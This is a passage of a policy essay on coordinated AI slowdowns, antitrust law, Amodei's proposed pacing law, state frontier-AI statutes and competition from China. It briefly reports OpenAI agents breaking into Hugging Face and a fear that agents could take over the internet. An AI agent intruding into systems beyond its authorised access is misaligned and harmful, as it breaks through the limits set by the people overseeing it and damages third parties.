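Ribera supports regulation as well as competition. In a September speech in New York, published by the European Commission, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence" in keeping markets open. That same week, she defended European regulation as a way to find out quickly where AI might cause problems, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026). The racing models assume that developers can cut safety as far as they like. If the law set a minimum safety level that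 every developer had to meet, an entrant could still make the race faster but could no longer gain by going below that minimum.

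## Agreements and laws that bind all rivals to the same limits

A constraint puts a developer at a disadvantage only if some of its rivals don't face it. If a law makes two developers both spend 5% of their compute on safeguards, neither loses ground to the other, however strong the feedback. In 2026 people at the leading AI companies began asking for shared limits. They first asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, then their chief executives publicly endorsed one, and by the end of the year Anthropic was proposing a law.

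### The call to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the improvement of the most capable models. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

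On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, he wrote, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

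1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The other steps depend on the first, because a developer that slows down needs a way to know that its rivals have done the same.

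Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that it was still unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

### Washington's response

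President Trump quickly rejected the idea. Gold (2026) reports in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that he wanted AI left "exactly where it is." Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China that the United States can best win with little regulation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture," an attempt by companies to get rules that serve them rather than the public.

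The companies also wanted protection from antitrust law. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin, but the company also asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Some senators had worked on a narrow exemption earlier in the year as part of the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

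On September 15, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By early October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the exemption the companies wanted as broad, though Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. The difference matters because a waiver for discussing test results would be much harder to abuse than one for agreeing on release dates.

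The White House accepted some common rules, as long as they were voluntary. On September 29 it announced an accord in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the companies keep their promises, none will save money by skipping audits that the others pay for. But the accord doesn't limit how fast any of them may build stronger models. Officials were considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

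### Why an agreement among rivals is legally risky

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through the public exchange of September 12, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

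Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the law at issue, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade." It doesn't apply to a company that pauses on its own, because that company has made no agreement. The plaintiffs accept this. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object only to the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

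To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies committed themselves to a common plan, not just that they held similar opinions. Three executives publicly agreed with a fourth, but their replies set no limits or dates and provided no way to check compliance. By mid-November Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger models on the market, which is hard to reconcile with a working agreement to hold back. The lawsuit looks weak, but a more specific agreement would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

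Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. If every baker in a town agrees to bake fewer loaves, customers pay more, and the court doesn't consider the bakers' motives. A joint pause looks similar because competitors agree not to develop or sell something.

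Even under the rule of reason, safety might not justify an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was bad in their own industry.

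Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. This distinguishes AI from most products, but less so from engineering, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who didn't hire the engineer.

### How the design of a pause changes the risk

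Felstead examines the legal risk of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other developers hear about the failure. They then pause work on similar models while researchers investigate. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance. The legal risk depends on what commits each developer to pause. The table follows Felstead's analysis, except for the last column, which is a rough judgment of how likely each design is to hold.

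| Design | Legal risk | Would it hold under competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | Poorly, since a rival can simply carry on |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failed test still halts its rivals | Fairly well, among those that sign |
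| The developers sign an agreement with one another | High, and possibly illegal *per se* | Fairly well, among those that sign |
| A statute requires every developer to stop at a set threshold | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Well, for every developer the law reaches |

The features that make a private agreement effective also make it legally dangerous. If developers promise to notify one another, allow inspections and accept penalties for cheating, they create written proof of the agreement and its terms. Without those features, each developer has good reason to suspect that the others will cheat.

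The risk of an antitrust suit can discourage cooperation even when the cooperation is legal. A successful plaintiff can collect three times their losses, other customers may bring similar suits, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. A company's lawyer may advise against an agreement even if they expect to win after years of litigation.

Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also discusses joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources. Two developers can test each other's models for dangerous behavior without agreeing to sell less. These measures could spread the expense of safety work, which would help small developers most, but they wouldn't make up for the time a developer loses by waiting.

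### An exemption, guidance or no change

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. It quotes seven anonymous answers and gives no vote count, so it is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

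Those who wanted no change said that courts can already tell honest safety cooperation from collusion. One suggested that developers work through a standard-setting organization, and another preferred direct regulation of AI. The larger group wanted the Justice Department to issue business review letters, in which it says whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One member of this group warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." Another pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption. Only one quoted expert was open to an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would risk "a slippery slope."

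With guidance, developers would know what federal officials will do, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue, a serious limit that the experts' answers don't address. Guidance might have made developers more comfortable about sharing test results, but it wouldn't have prevented September's lawsuit. An exemption could prevent such a suit, though it would also remove a check on companies that use safety talks to discuss prices or release dates. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. According to Felstead, several submissions include requests for protection for safety work.

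Both options allow competitors to cooperate but don't require it, which is a problem for a developer worried about careless rivals. If four developers agree to wait 60 days and a fifth refuses, the fifth gains 60 days on the others, and only a law can make it wait too.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay outlining such a law. The law's five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A government agency, or testers it licensed, could block a model's release or stop its training.

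The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has so far imposed only 14 days on itself. At the current growth of training compute, a 14-day delay equals losing about 6% of a developer's compute, and a delay of 60 to 90 days equals losing 23% to 33%. These are upper limits, because research continues with older models during the wait. Anthropic will accept a short delay alone and proposes a much longer one if its rivals must accept it too, which is roughly what the collective action problem predicts.

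Besides postponing pretraining and moving staff to safety work, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. No law required these steps, and Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic partly met Sacks's dare by slowing down first. OpenAI called for shared limits the same day, in an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. But the essay named no waiting period and no one to enforce the limits, as Parekh explains in a second post (2026).

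How much a law helps careful developers depends on what it limits. In September, Amodei suggested that a law could cap the compute developers use to make models more capable, or block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the threshold. Under a compute cap, careless and careful developers move at about the same speed. With a threshold, a careless developer has to stop while one that built the safeguards can continue, so safety work becomes a competitive advantage.

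Limits tied to a model's risks depend on reliable tests, and Anthropic cited the lack of them when it weakened its scaling policy in February. A regulator would also lack reliable tests, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would dispute its findings. A compute cap is cruder but easier to check.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. The president, who has rejected a slowdown, would still have to sign it.

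### What state laws already require

Three states have passed laws for frontier developers. The dates and duties in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
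| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The laws' main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, which spares universities and most start-ups. California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 16 times as many as the larger Apertus model used.

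Lawfare, a legal website, notes that start-ups dispute whether the revenue thresholds protect them. Large customers and investors may ask a small developer for the same documents that the law requires of a large one. The thresholds also give little protection to a company that has just crossed them. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual sales, but about 0.015% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. A duty that grew with the number of users or the capability of the models would be fairer to new entrants.

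These laws require transparency much more than equal safeguards. A large developer in California must follow its published framework, but it decides most of what the framework says and may revise it if it publishes the change and the reasons. A developer that makes strict promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

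Anthropic supported several state transparency laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Independent audits, like those in Illinois, go further because they make it harder for a company to look careful without being careful.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a common rule on training data. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, wherever they train the models. If regulators enforce this well, a developer that honors opt-outs will lose little to rivals in the European market. The rule doesn't require consent from owners who never opted out, so it helps less for developers like Moonvalley that license all their training data.

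### Do common rules protect the leaders?

Like Sacks and the Trump administration, other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse," though they want safety talks to continue in another form. Mistral and other European companies made a similar accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic is winning the race.

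A joint slowdown could be profitable even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. If competition forces the developer to replace it after eight months, the developer makes $2 billion, or $250 million a month. If all developers agree to wait twelve months, the developer makes $6 billion, or $500 million a month. Its monthly profit doubles, while customers wait longer for better models. Developers who want safety and developers who only want the profit could therefore propose the same agreement, so a court or regulator needs outside evidence that the extra time goes into safety work.

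The accusation of regulatory capture fits Amodei's proposed law less well. Rules that protect incumbents usually burden challengers, but this law would burden companies at or near the frontier and leave smaller ones alone. While the leaders waited, companies behind them could catch up. Amodei also says federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that obeying it shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits. Companies trying to capture a regulator usually ask for federal law that overrides state rules and shields them from lawsuits.

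Some of the suspicion is still reasonable. A challenger such as Mistral would be exempt from the rules until it became a serious rival, and would then need an agency's permission to train its next model. Anthropic and OpenAI would already have the staff and experience to deal with that agency. Anthropic also hasn't always followed its stated principles when drafting legislation, since the leaked bill that Mowshowitz examined would have overridden a great deal of state law.

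The charge of capture is stronger against the exemption than against the law, because the exemption would give the leading companies a new freedom and no new duties, while the law would give them duties that an outside agency could enforce. Felstead argues that a law requiring pauses would also largely remove the antitrust problem. Ferguson is right that asking for both looks suspicious. The most charitable explanation is that a law may take years and the companies want permission to cooperate in the meantime. A temporary exemption limited to safety tests, with a government official present and a public record of what the companies agreed to, would fit that explanation much better than a broad exemption.

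### The rivals that stay unbound

An American law can put American developers on equal terms, but Chinese developers can still continue at full speed. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In his second essay, Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than six to twelve months.

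Those leads are short compared with the time he hopes to gain. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months at their present speed. If they slow to two-thirds of that speed, they will get there in 36 months, giving safety researchers an extra year. A Chinese developer that is nine months behind and doesn't slow down will get there in 33 months, three months before the Americans.

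Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American methods and train on the answers of American models. Tighter export controls could slow them further. Amodei wants those controls, and they fit his plan because they would let American developers wait longer without falling behind. They would also weaken Anthropic's competitors, so both his safety argument and his commercial interest favor them.

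Chinese developers are subject to their country's own AI regulations, but Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having the same debate about slowing down. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help contain an accident, but it doesn't let either side verify how fast the other is training.

Thresholds also leave out some capable rivals. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a twentieth of the compute in California's threshold, yet the model slightly outscored Grok 4. Lawmakers could use capability tests instead. They could apply the tests to any company that sells in their market, as the EU does with its opt-out rules. That would cover a Chinese company that wants American or European customers, but it would have little effect on one that doesn't need those customers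 and publishes its weights.
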